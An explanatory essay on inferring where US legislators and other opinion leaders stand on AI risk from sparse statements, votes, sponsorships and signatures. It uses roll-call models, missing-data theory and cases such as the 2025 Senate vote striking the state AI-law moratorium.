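# Estimating where policymakers and opinion leaders stand on AI risk when the public record is thin

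## What is being estimated, and why the record is thin

Estimating where policymakers and opinion leaders stand on AI risk means inferring, from incomplete evidence, what legislators, officials and other influential people think about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what they want governments to do. Political scientists have long estimated ideology this way, mostly from votes. Journalists, campaigners and hobbyists now do the same for AI and publish the results as scorecards, trackers and stakeholder maps, which chart the estimated position and influence of each person who matters to a decision. Most of the AI-specific evidence concerns the US Congress, and even there it is scarce. In 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS looked for statements and bills from as many members as possible and found enough to classify 256, a little under half of the 535 who can vote.

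Suppose a second-term representative from a farming district sits on the agriculture committee, votes with the party, posts about crop insurance and has never said anything in public about AI risk. An analyst could look up the member's party, district and committee, and find out what similar colleagues have said, but that supports only a guess about members of this type. This particular member may never have thought about the subject, may have thought about it and been unconcerned, or may be frightened and prefer not to say so. "Silence" covers all three cases and means only that there is no record from which anyone could code a position.

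### Belief, preference, statement and behaviour

Estimating a person's position is difficult partly because people use the word "position" for four different things. A private belief is what a person thinks is true, for instance that AI could escape human control. A policy preference is what the person would choose if the choice were free and secret. A stated position is what the person tells an audience, and behaviour is what the person does, such as voting, sponsoring, signing or bargaining.

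A politician's private beliefs, policy preferences, public statements and votes can all differ. Suppose a senator privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten. If it were up to her, companies would have to pass federal safety tests before releasing a powerful model. She tells a business audience at home that America must beat China and should trust its innovators. Then, on July 1, 2025, she votes to strip out the state-law moratorium, a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, because her governor asked her to. An analyst who had only the speech would classify her as hands-off, while one who had only the vote would call her a defender of state regulation, a subject on which she has no strong view. Neither analyst would have reason to suspect how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

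The senator is invented, but the moratorium was real, and the Senate did remove it that day. NOTUS reported that so many people had condemned the proposal by then that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice. A vote under such pressure is weak evidence of what any one of them preferred.

Statements also shift with the audience. At a roundtable in early 2026, Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, warned that unless lawmakers dealt with AI's challenges "we're going to have a revolution on our hands", a remark posted on his office's website. NOTUS classed Min as critical of AI based on that remark. When NOTUS asked him whether that was right, Min replied with a milder statement that praised AI's innovation and listed safety and jobs among the challenges, and NOTUS changed the label to "mixed". Both are stated positions, and their wording doesn't show which is closer to what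 Min believes.

Some behaviour never reaches the public record. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, had to rely on a Semafor story based on unnamed sources for news of negotiations among lawmakers. A member who is heavily involved in such talks can look inactive to outsiders.

### Several questions inside "AI risk"

An estimate also has to specify the question, because "Where does this member stand on AI risk?" combines at least six. Could advanced AI cause mass death or loss of human control? (Catastrophic-risk concern means believing that it could.) Should government regulate the companies that build AI? Should the states or the federal government write the rules? How much should competition with China count? Are new data centres welcome? What should happen to people whose jobs disappear?

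Policymakers' views on AI often don't divide neatly into worry and enthusiasm. *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) quotes Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, as saying that "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this". He went on to say that the cat was out of the bag and that the race was on to win AI, so he expressed unease without calling for a slowdown. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the US fell behind China all other risks would seem tame. She ranked the other risks lower but did not deny them, so a coder who marked her as unconcerned would be adding something she did not say.

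Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, is harder still to place. At a House hearing in June 2025, he played a clip from *The Matrix*, described an AI army that had broken loose from human control, and said this was a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (U.S. Congress, 2025). He then argued that China is trying to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. His main fear could be AI that nobody controls or AI that Beijing controls, and the passage supports both readings. Krishnamoorthi has also worked on an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to be aligned with human values, which provides a second clue that is missing for most members.

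Support for a bill that affects both state and federal rules is also hard to interpret. NOTUS describes a House bill, introduced in 2026 by one Republican and one Democrat, that would set some national safety guidelines and stop states from regulating AI developers. A supporter of that bill might want more regulation than exists now or less than the states are about to impose. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, sponsored a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, but he also posted a video with a caption saying that of course AI is not inherently bad.

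Policymakers who want AI rules can still disagree about which ones. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group of Democrats seeking a compromise and another seeking sweeping regulation. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found the same kind of disagreement across Congress, with growing pressure to address the risks but little agreement about how.

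Some trackers do rate these questions separately. Roe scored each member on how seriously they take AGI, on concern about human extinction and on focus on China. Newsweek's scorecard, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), rates regulation, economy, jobs, safety and national security. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) grades what members have said about catastrophe ("x-risk" means existential risk) and lists their stated positions on four policy topics beside the grade. Anyone who combines such ratings into one number assumes that the answers are correlated, which the members described above give reason to doubt.

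### Who leaves what kind of record

Legislators leave the fullest public record. They vote and sponsor bills, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They also speak at hearings and make public demands. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats called on the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Legislators disclose their finances too, and Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) covers an analysis of members' household investments in AI companies and infrastructure. An investment is evidence of an incentive, but a member who owns AI shares can still fear the technology.

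Other people whose views matter don't vote on legislation. Presidents make remarks and issue executive orders, which can conflict. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump has largely brushed off the concerns, while NOTUS mentions his order adding some oversight of AI companies. Clergy leave sermons and open letters, and commentators and politicians out of office write essays. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* points to an essay by Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, and another by the founders of the news site Axios.

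Scientists' papers, interviews and posts need to be read as carefully as anything a politician says. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Read strictly, his statement is about what developers in general believe. A coder who records it as Marks's own belief is making a small inference, though probably a safe one.

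The record is thin even for members of Congress, who speak publicly as part of their job, partly because the question of AI catastrophe hardly ever comes to a vote. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, but introducing a bill commits only its sponsors. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged in September 2026 that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills. A vote on that measure would not have shown where members stood on catastrophe. Votes are also scarce on gun control, which Americans have argued about for far longer. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, point out that most sessions of Congress hold none on the issue.

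The other reason is timing. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm on Capitol Hill in the week when Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. A tracker compiled in August 2026 would have missed everything members said that week. Some politicians have stated their positions clearly. That same month, Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose one. Statistical models are for estimating the positions of people who have been less clear than Sanders.

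### Measuring something nobody can see

A belief about AI catastrophe is a latent quantity, which means that nobody can observe it directly and an analyst has to infer it from things that people can observe. The link between the two is a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the hidden quantity produces the visible acts. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin with a person's height, where the model is about as simple as a model can be:

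measurement = true height + error

If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the average of many measurements closes in on the true height.

The same equation applies to a legislator, with the score for each public remark on the left and the member's real level of concern on the right, but now part of the error does not cancel. Suppose a member's concern is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the member tones down every public remark by 3 points to stay in step with the party. The scores will scatter around 4, and adding more remarks will only make the average settle closer to 4. Error that leans one way is called bias, and it does the most damage when it differs between groups. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height as people report it on dating websites. Both sexes exaggerate, but men exaggerate more, so a comparison of men with women will be wrong however many profiles it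 includes. Similarly, if one party's members tone down their fears and the other party's members play theirs up, a chart of the two parties will show a gap wider than the real one.

A reliable method gives similar answers when someone repeats it on similar material. If two coders read the same speech and one marks the speaker "alarmed" while the other marks "neutral", the label depends on the coder as much as on the speech. A score that changes between August and September is not necessarily unreliable, because the member may have changed their mind, as some probably did after that September's warnings. The biased scores in the example above would easily pass a reliability check, because they would come out at about 4 every time.

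Construct validity is whether a score measures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American healthcare, where some hospital programmes for very sick patients chose whom to enrol by predicted cost of care, on the theory that expensive patients are the neediest. But patients who had trouble getting care cost less, however ill they were. Counting how often a member mentions AI danger has the same flaw. A member who chairs a technology subcommittee has an opportunity to speak publicly every week and a representative from a farming district does not, so the count partly measures opportunity to speak.

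Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, which is about AI-generated data in economics, insist on defining a concept before measuring it, precisely enough that the definition can be wrong. A score can then be checked against what it should correlate with and what it should be distinct from. A score for catastrophic-risk concern should tend to be higher among sponsors of bills about losing control of AI. If it could be predicted almost exactly from party membership, or from hostility to big technology companies, it would probably be measuring one of those instead. Agreement between two trackers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may rely on the same press releases. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about scores for the risk of reoffending. Several of those scores use arrests as a proxy for crimes, so they would agree with one another even where arrests are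 a poor proxy.

### Three reasons a position can be missing

Some members have said nothing about AI risk, so their positions are missing data. Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, following a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976.

Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to anyone's characteristics or views. If a server fault erases a tracker's files on fifty members at random, for example, the remaining files are still a fair sample of the whole.

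Data are missing at random when the gaps follow a pattern that the analyst can explain with observed information. The name is confusing, because this is a weaker condition than missing completely at random. Members of the commerce committee, for example, sit through AI hearings and talk about AI more than members of the agriculture committee. If worried and unworried members of each committee are equally likely to speak up, an analyst can use the views of those who speak to estimate the views of those on the same committee who don't. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) wrote *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* because researchers so often confuse the two conditions.

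Missingness is nonignorable when it depends on the missing answer itself, even after accounting for everything observed. Suppose two members of Congress share a party and a committee and represent similar districts. One fears an AI catastrophe but keeps quiet because the president has dismissed such fears. The other has no such fear and says so openly. Because the silence is strategic, the views of people who speak are a misleading guide to the views of those who don't. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* notes that this case calls for an explicit model of why the data are missing, specific to each problem.

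An estimate based on the members who speak can be far off if worried and unworried members speak at different rates. Suppose that 100 members of one party are alike in everything an analyst can see, and that 40 are worried about catastrophe and 60 are not. If half of each group speaks, the analyst hears 20 worried members and 30 unworried ones and correctly puts concern at 40 percent. If a quarter of the worried and three quarters of the unworried speak, the analyst hears 10 and 45 and puts concern at 18 percent. A party with only 18 worried members, in which everybody is equally likely to speak, would produce almost exactly the same 10 and 45, so the analyst can't tell the two parties apart from these counts alone.

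The analyst therefore can't tell from the statements alone which party is the real one. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that observed data can rule out "completely at random", for example by showing that one committee talks more than another, but cannot distinguish "at random" from the nonignorable case. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, add that "missing at random" describes the analyst's assumed model of how the gaps arose, which may be wrong. Choosing between the models requires knowledge from outside the record. For the representative from the farming district, that means finding out whether anyone has ever asked about AI, and how much an honest answer would have hurt them politically.

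## Recorded votes

A legislator can avoid talking about AI, but a recorded vote, or roll call, shows whether each member voted yes, voted no or didn't vote. Members also all respond to the same question on the same day, unlike in speeches. Political scientists have developed good methods over several decades for estimating ideology from these votes. The methods require votes on which members disagree for reasons related to the subject, and such votes on AI are hard to find in Congress.

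### How votes become positions on a scale

Picture a line running from left to right. Each member has a favourite point on it, the ideal point, and likes policies less the further they lie from that point. A bill offers a choice between two outcomes on the line: Y, the policy if the bill passes, and N, the policy if it fails. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a member at x dislikes each outcome by the square of its distance from x. The advantage of passing the bill is then

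(x − N)² − (x − Y)² = 2(Y − N)x − (Y² − N²)

Members also vote for reasons that have nothing to do with the line, such as a favour owed to a colleague, and Clinton and colleagues treat these as random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with spread σ, dividing by σ gives the probability of a yes vote:

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α)

where β = 2(Y − N)/σ and α = (Y² − N²)/σ. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The important quantity for AI is β, the vote's discrimination, which is how sharply the vote separates members at different points of the line. It is large when the two outcomes are far apart compared with the noise. Dividing α by β gives the point halfway between the outcomes, where a member would be indifferent. Educational testers use the same formula to mark exams, with a pupil's ability in place of x and a question's difficulty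 in place of α.

On a vote with β = 1.5 and α = 0, a member at −1 votes yes with a probability of about 0.07, and a member at +1 with a probability of about 0.93. An analyst who thinks a member is equally likely to be at either point, and then sees a yes vote, should be about 93 percent confident that the member is at +1.

On a vote with β = 0.1 and α = −2.3, the probabilities of a yes are 0.986 and 0.992, so a yes should move the analyst only from 50 percent to 50.1. A member would have to vote yes on more than 450 such measures for the analyst to learn as much as from a single yes on the first vote. Even a no is weak evidence, since it raises the probability of −1 to only 63 percent. The point of indifference is −23, which is so low that every member is on the yes side, and the few who vote no do so mainly because of noise.

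In practice, nobody knows x, β or α. A Senate of the late 1990s, with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes, gives 1,168 unknown numbers. The software starts with guesses about the members' positions, works out what the bills must have been like if those guesses were right, revises the positions to fit the bills, and repeats this many times. The analyst also has to fix the scale, because votes alone can't show which end is the left or how long a unit is. Clinton and colleagues suggest putting Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. What the line measures depends on the votes used. If most of them split the parties over taxes and spending, the line measures positions on taxes and spending, even if the analyst labels it something else.

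The older standard method is NOMINATE, by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. Clinton and Jackman (2009) explain in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* that it differs from methods based on squared distances mainly in the shape it assumes for members' preferences. Under NOMINATE, a member's support for a policy falls with distance along a bell curve, so a member far from both outcomes hardly cares which one wins, whereas with squared distances that member cares more. Odd votes by extreme members therefore shift a NOMINATE estimate less. The choice of method rarely matters in a large, well-behaved set of votes. When Clinton and colleagues ran both methods on House votes from 1999 and 2000, the two sets of ideal points correlated at 0.996.

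For AI, a default setting in NOMINATE matters more than the shape of the curve. The program drops any roll call with less than 2.5 percent of the votes on the losing side. Clinton and colleagues drop only unanimous votes. This lets them tell extreme members apart a little better, but a very lopsided vote still adds almost no information about most members' positions.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

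The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the state-law moratorium from the budget package. NOMINATE would discard this vote by default. Under the other method, it would look much like the second vote in the example, where nearly everyone votes yes whatever their position.

Two of the individual votes are misleading if taken at face value. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had led the push for the moratorium, but he voted to remove it. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that over the weekend Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children and country musicians. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell,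 a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise, blamed China and Governor Gavin Newsom among others, and after four in the morning voted with everyone else to strike the provision.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. Brown and O'Brien mention that he opposed the wider budget bill, so it is unclear how much his vote had to do with AI, even though the roll call alone makes him look like the one senator determined to stop states from regulating it.

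The other votes are hard to interpret too. In the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and hoped for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Blackburn spoke on the floor about children and entertainers. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, Senate rules keep most non-budgetary policy out of a budget bill, so Cruz had rewritten the ban as a condition for receiving extra federal broadband funds. A senator could therefore have voted to strike it for the sake of rural broadband without having any opinion on AI.

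Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. If he was right, many senators would have accepted some version of it on Monday and voted against it on Tuesday, when a vote to keep it would have annoyed their governors without changing the result. Cruz claimed that the five-year compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it. The Senate never held a roll call on that version, which might have been close and would have separated senators who objected to any moratorium from those who objected to the one they rejected.

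### Marjorie Taylor Greene and the budget package

The House had already voted on the moratorium as part of a budget package, which it passed by a single vote on May 22, 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes. On June 3 she posted that she had not known about the section, which was on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted no if she had. In the post, which the Washington Examiner (2025) printed, she objected that the clause violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Two days later, at a House hearing on AI covered by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, she said, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security".

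Her explanation deserves some suspicion, because a politician might say this to escape blame for an unpopular vote. But she also promised to vote against the package if it came back with the clause, which was a serious threat to her own party's main bill because the first House vote had been so close. She never had to follow through, because the Senate removed the moratorium clause before the House passed the package on July 3, by 218 to 214.

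The spatial model assumes that a member compares two outcomes and knows what both are. Greene did not know the bill contained the moratorium on state AI laws, so her position on those laws had no effect on her vote. Colleagues who had read page 278 had to weigh the clause together with the rest of the bill, including tax rates and border spending, and unless they cared about the clause a great deal, the other provisions decided their vote. Votes against the bill are also ambiguous. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the clause was one reason he opposed the bill, but a Democrat who liked the moratorium and hated the tax cuts would also have voted no. An outsider can distinguish Lieu from such a Democrat only by his statement.

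### AI roll calls in 2026

Of the AI-related votes the press covered in 2026, the best documented concerned electricity. On September 16 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider rules requiring data centres to pay some of the costs of new power generation. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, reports the tally as 417 to 3. Only 0.7 percent of the votes were on the losing side, so NOMINATE would drop this vote as well. Almost nobody objected to a bill that only required regulators to consider rules, but a tougher one might have forced Republicans to choose between President Trump, who was loudly defending data centres at the time, and their constituents' electricity bills.

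Senate Democrats blocked the bill because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The formula doesn't fit a bill that is too weak for people at one end of the line and too strong for people at the other, because βx − α can only rise throughout or fall throughout as x increases. Estimating positions from such a vote will either place the strictest regulators next to the industry's friends or give a discrimination near zero, and neither result shows what the objectors wanted.

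A bigger package followed in November. It included a clause making AI companies and data-centre developers cover the cost of the power and grid upgrades they need, but its main purpose was to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take it up. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists the senators who voted no, including Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who had both sponsored the amendment against the moratorium the year before. A senator could have voted no because they opposed faster approvals for big energy projects, even while agreeing that data centres should cover their own energy costs, so a no vote doesn't show that a senator sided with the data centres, as the headline suggests.

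With a quarter of the senators on the losing side, this vote passes any filter for lopsidedness. Its discrimination (β) may well be high, perhaps because it separates senators very sharply on environmental review. A high β shows that a vote divides members along some line, but an analyst has to read the bill to find out which. Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026) records that by November 20 the package had passed with eleven fewer yes votes than it had at the start. The tally can't show whether the data-centre clause contributed to the drop.

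### What never comes to a recorded vote

Many legislatures record only a minority of their votes. In the European Parliament, for example, members often vote without a roll call unless somebody requests one. In *Off the Record*, Carrubba and colleagues compared recorded and unrecorded votes there over a year. They argue that people request roll calls for political reasons, such as keeping their own party in line or embarrassing another. If so, recorded votes are likely to be unrepresentative on the very matters scholars use them to study, such as party unity.

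Congress records plenty of votes, but when a bill never reaches the floor, most members don't have to take a recorded position on it. AI safety bills stalled at several stages in the autumn of 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, including one that would have imposed incident reporting and outside audits on developers of advanced AI. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection was enough to block a Senate bill by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. That objection is on the record, but no other senator had to take a position.

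Party leaders count votes privately before they schedule one, and they have good reason to avoid questions that split their own members. Suppose ten AI proposals are in circulation and the majority party is divided on eight of them. If its leaders allow votes only on the other two, the public record will show a party united on AI. The leaders blocked the other eight votes because of what those votes would have revealed, so this is nonignorable missingness again, but here whole questions are missing, rather than individual people as before.

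This kind of selection also affects how to interpret these models' accuracy. In the House of 1999 and 2000, a model that placed members on a single left–right line correctly predicted 89.9 percent of 444,326 individual votes. Clinton and colleagues found that only 66 of 1,073 roll calls failed to separate members along that line, and only two of those were closer than 60 to 40. So nearly every close vote in that House was a left–right vote. American legislators may disagree along one line about almost everything, or leaders may have kept off the floor many of the issues on which they disagree in other ways, and AI may still be one of those issues.

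### Party pressure

If a member votes with the party out of fear or loyalty, the member's estimated ideal point will differ from the true one. Suppose two members of opposing parties both have ideal points of exactly 0. Without party pressure, each would have a probability of one half of voting yes on the first vote in the example (β = 1.5, α = 0). If party pressure shifts the value inside the Φ by one unit, towards yes for one member and towards no for the other, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16. If the same happens on vote after vote, an analyst who ignores the pressure will place the members far apart, at +0.67 and −0.67, even though their true ideal points are the same.

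Clinton and colleagues show how to allow for party-wide pressure by adding a term δ to the formula for members of one party. The analyst can estimate only the difference in pressure between the two parties, and has to name some votes on which neither party faced pressure as a baseline for comparing Democrats with Republicans. Congress has held so few votes on AI that none would be left over to serve as that baseline. Pressure that affects a whole party may also come from activists or lobbyists, so it isn't proof that party leaders pressed their members.

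The same paper has a good example of a voting record that moved a long way without any obvious change in beliefs. In May 2001 Senator James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican party, which gave Democrats control of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues estimated every senator's position from 148 votes before the switch and 349 after it. Jeffords moved to the left, as expected. But Tom Daschle, the Democrat who became majority leader because of the switch, moved 31 places to the right, from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. Clinton and colleagues suggest that majority leaders may moderate to speak for the whole party, though they don't generalise from one Congress. It seems much less likely that Jeffords's switch changed Daschle's beliefs about policy that much.

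Party discipline is usually tighter in parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where a government needs its majority to stay in office and parties punish members who vote against them. If every MP follows the party line, the formula separates government from opposition but can't distinguish individuals within either group, so most MPs' votes on AI would show only their party. The formula can also misplace MPs who rebel. A left-wing MP who votes against a left-wing government's AI bill because it is too weak will appear closer to the conservative opposition than they are.

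### What state legislatures' votes show

American state legislatures started voting on AI earlier than Congress did, and they have held enough votes for a statistical study. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, began with a list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They found 32 roll calls on final passage, held between 2019 and 2022, with more than 1,700 individual votes. Two coders independently read the bills and marked those that dealt with consumer protection, meaning that they guarded the public against misuse of AI, banned discrimination or promoted equal opportunity. The coders included a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition but not a Utah bill setting up AI projects between universities and companies.

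The researchers then estimated how a legislator's party and general left–right score were related to voting yes, controlling for state conditions such as unemployment. On consumer-protection bills, Democrats had a 99.8 percent probability of voting yes and Republicans 84 percent. Conservative legislators were also less likely than others to vote yes, even after accounting for party. On the remaining bills, mostly about economic development, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference. The period is short, but AI votes became more partisan over it. At first they divided the parties less than other votes did, and by the last year they divided them more than the average vote.

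The party gap is real, but the best guess for a legislator of either party on one of these bills is yes. Party matters most for interpreting the rare no vote. In a chamber evenly split between the parties, those percentages imply that about 99 out of 100 no votes would come from Republicans. Parinandi and colleagues point out that bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so the figures also reflect selection. Legislators who disliked an AI bill may have blocked it in committee, which these data don't cover.

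The results also may not fully apply today. In the podcast episode *Making AI policy* (Grossmann, 2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data stop in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. He said that politicians of both parties now see AI as a source of investment and that many Democrats have become more hesitant to regulate it. Asked about extinction and mass unemployment, he said that states were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem". The study's votes concern hiring software and facial recognition, so a legislator's record on them is evidence of attitudes to discrimination and business regulation, but hardly any evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

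### Reading AI positions off left–right scores

Nearly every member of Congress has a general left–right score, including those who have never mentioned AI. For some questions, it is reasonable to use that score to estimate a member's position. The state evidence suggests that if a bill would put new duties on companies to protect consumers, Democrats will be more supportive than Republicans, and moderates more supportive than hard conservatives. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, likewise found that Democrats in Congress generally favour stricter regulation. The left–right score is a decent guide to how the two parties will differ on average.

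Past roll calls give the shortcut some further support. The figures for 1999 and 2000 suggest that new issues in Congress tend to divide members along the old line once they come to a close vote. The rising partisanship of state AI votes also supports it. Someone who had to predict the tally of a close congressional vote on AI regulation several years from now, and knew only the members' general scores, should probably use them.

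Touchberry also found, however, that lawmakers' individual positions today vary widely within each party. The moratorium is the clearest case. Cruz championed it, while Greene, Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri, who are conservative Republicans like him, opposed it. Outside Congress, 17 Republican governors came out against it, as did both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. A left–right score that put Cruz and Greene close together would accurately describe their voting in general but would not show which of them wanted states to be free to regulate AI. Democrats are divided over data centres. Parinandi mentions that Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, is trying to make the state a hub for them, while Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, wants to halt their construction.

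An analyst can check the shortcut before relying on it by comparing, within each party, the left–right scores of members whose positions on an AI question are known. For example, 30 Republicans might be known to want federal law to override state AI rules, and another 30 known to oppose this. If the two groups have about the same average score, using the score to classify a silent Republican is no better than tossing a coin. A score that only distinguishes Democrats from Republicans adds no information beyond the member's party. The check assumes that the members who have spoken resemble those who haven't, which may be false for the reasons given earlier.

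The check can't use votes to measure concern about catastrophic risk, because none of the roll calls described here was about catastrophe. Members' statements give little reason for confidence in the shortcut. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Greene, at the other end of the usual scale, justified her opposition to the moratorium partly by saying that even the experts have no idea what AI may be capable of.

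### A separate position for AI

If AI doesn't fit the left–right line, a model can give it a separate one. Several recent models do this by allowing each member a different ideal point in each policy area. The formula stays the same, except that x becomes the member's position in the policy area the vote is about, such as technology or defence. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples of such work from 2021 onwards.

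The drawback is that each area needs enough votes of its own. Suppose an analyst starts with no idea where a member stands on AI, on a scale where the standard deviation across members is 1. Three votes as sharp as the first one in the example, each with its point of indifference exactly at the member's position, would reduce the uncertainty from 1 to roughly 0.43. The member could still be a moderate or well out towards one end. Ten votes like the second one would leave the uncertainty above 0.99. The 99–1 and 417–3 votes are of this second kind, so adding more like them barely helps.

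A modeller can compensate for the shortage of AI votes by assuming that a member's position on AI is probably close to their position on everything else, unless the AI votes show otherwise. This is a sensible starting point when there are a hundred AI votes to correct it, but with only two or three, the assumption almost entirely determines the estimate. The result is then essentially the member's left–right score relabelled as a score on AI.

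Lee and colleagues place members and bills together on a map, where a member is more likely to vote for a nearby bill. They use ordinary straight-line distance, while older methods use squared distances and bell curves. To test the map, they simulated a legislature with two parties of 80, each split into a majority faction of 70 and a minority faction of 10, and gave it 200 party-line bills and 50 bills specific to each of the four factions. The older methods grouped the four factions into roughly two clusters, one for each party, while the new map kept them apart. The map of the real House of 2023 and 2024 placed bills on war powers and surveillance between the Squad, on the Democratic left, and the Freedom Caucus, on the Republican right.

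If a few members of each party share a fear of advanced AI, their votes might form this sort of pattern, and a conventional left–right scale could easily hide it. But the invented legislature voted on 400 bills, half of them chosen to reveal the factions, and Congress has held far fewer votes on AI.

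## Sponsored bills, signatures, donations and online ties

Members of Congress who have never voted on AI catastrophe can still sponsor a bill about it or sign a letter, and people outside Congress can sign statements and give money. These acts are the main evidence about anyone who has no vote. They are harder to use than roll calls in one respect, because a letter lists only the people who signed it, while a roll call also lists those who voted no.

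### What a missing signature means

In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a plan for federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, to stop people using them for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes it as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. Romney has since retired. The other three are still in the Senate, but none of them was a cosponsor of Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in June 2026, when LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* listed only Richard Blumenthal, who had introduced the bill with Hawley, and Marsha Blackburn. An analyst who marked every senator not backing the bill as unconcerned would have been wrong about Reed, Moran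 and King.

People leave bills and letters unsigned for many reasons. Perhaps nobody asked them. Members of Congress often cosponsor hundreds of bills in two years, mostly ones that a colleague or campaigner brought to them. Others may object to a single clause. Hawley's bill would have the Department of Energy draw up options for extreme cases, including nationalisation, which could put off a Republican who agrees with the rest. British ministers have to defend government policy in public, so a minister who privately agrees with a campaign's statement will not normally sign it. Others may be afraid of losing donors.

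Machine-learning researchers call this kind of record positive-unlabelled data, because some people have a known positive label and everyone else has no label at all. Suppose that 10 of 100 members sign a statement that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody signs without believing it. If 20 members believe it and half of them signed, then 10 of the 90 non-signers believe it too, which is 11 percent. If 80 members believe it and one in eight signed, then 70 of the 90 non-signers believe it, which is 78 percent. The list of ten names is the same in both cases. In general,

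share who sign = share who hold the view × probability that someone who holds it signs

and the analyst sees only the left side. Any level of belief from 10 to 100 percent would fit.

Signatures are much easier to interpret with a list of who was invited to sign. Suppose the organisers asked 25 of the 100 members, and 10 signed. Then at least 40 percent of those asked hold the view. The other 15 had some reason to decline, but it may have been the wording. The signatures provide almost no evidence about the 75 members who weren't asked. Organisers tend to start with people they expect to agree, so 40 percent is probably too high a guess for the rest.

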